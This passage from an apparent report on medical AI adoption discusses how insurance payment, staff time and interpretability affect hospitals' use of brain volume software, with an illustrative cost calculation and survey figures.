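Testing and monitoring take staff time, and in the United States payment affects whether hospitals adopt a tool. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that insurers cover FDA-cleared devices regardless of evidence on outcomes, so companies have little reason to run trials. This no longer describes brain volume software well, since the Medicare contractor CGS stopped paying separately for it in January 2026, citing weak evidence.

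Without a separate payment, the hospital has to justify the software's cost some other way. Suppose, using invented prices, that the software costs $50 a scan and saves a radiologist one minute per scan, and that the radiologist's time costs $300 an hour. On 1,000 scans, the hospital would spend $50,000 and save $5,000. It would need to believe that better diagnosis was worth the other $45,000, but studies have rarely measured that benefit. If the hospital instead runs the software only for patients whose private insurer pays, its monitoring data will cover only those patients.

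Hospitals face obstacles besides cost. Pemberton and colleagues cite a survey of 193 European centres in which 81% routinely rated brain shrinkage by eye on a standard scale, while under 6% regularly used volume reports. Respondents blamed limited availability, lack of time and difficulty interpreting the results. The survey predates many current products, but making the software free would not make its results easier to interpret.

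Insurers could eventually pay only accredited hospitals, which would give hospitals a financial reason to run acceptance tests and monitor drift. But accreditation would not answer the objection from CGS, because a hospital can test a tool thoroughly and still have no evidence that measuring brain volume improves patients' care.
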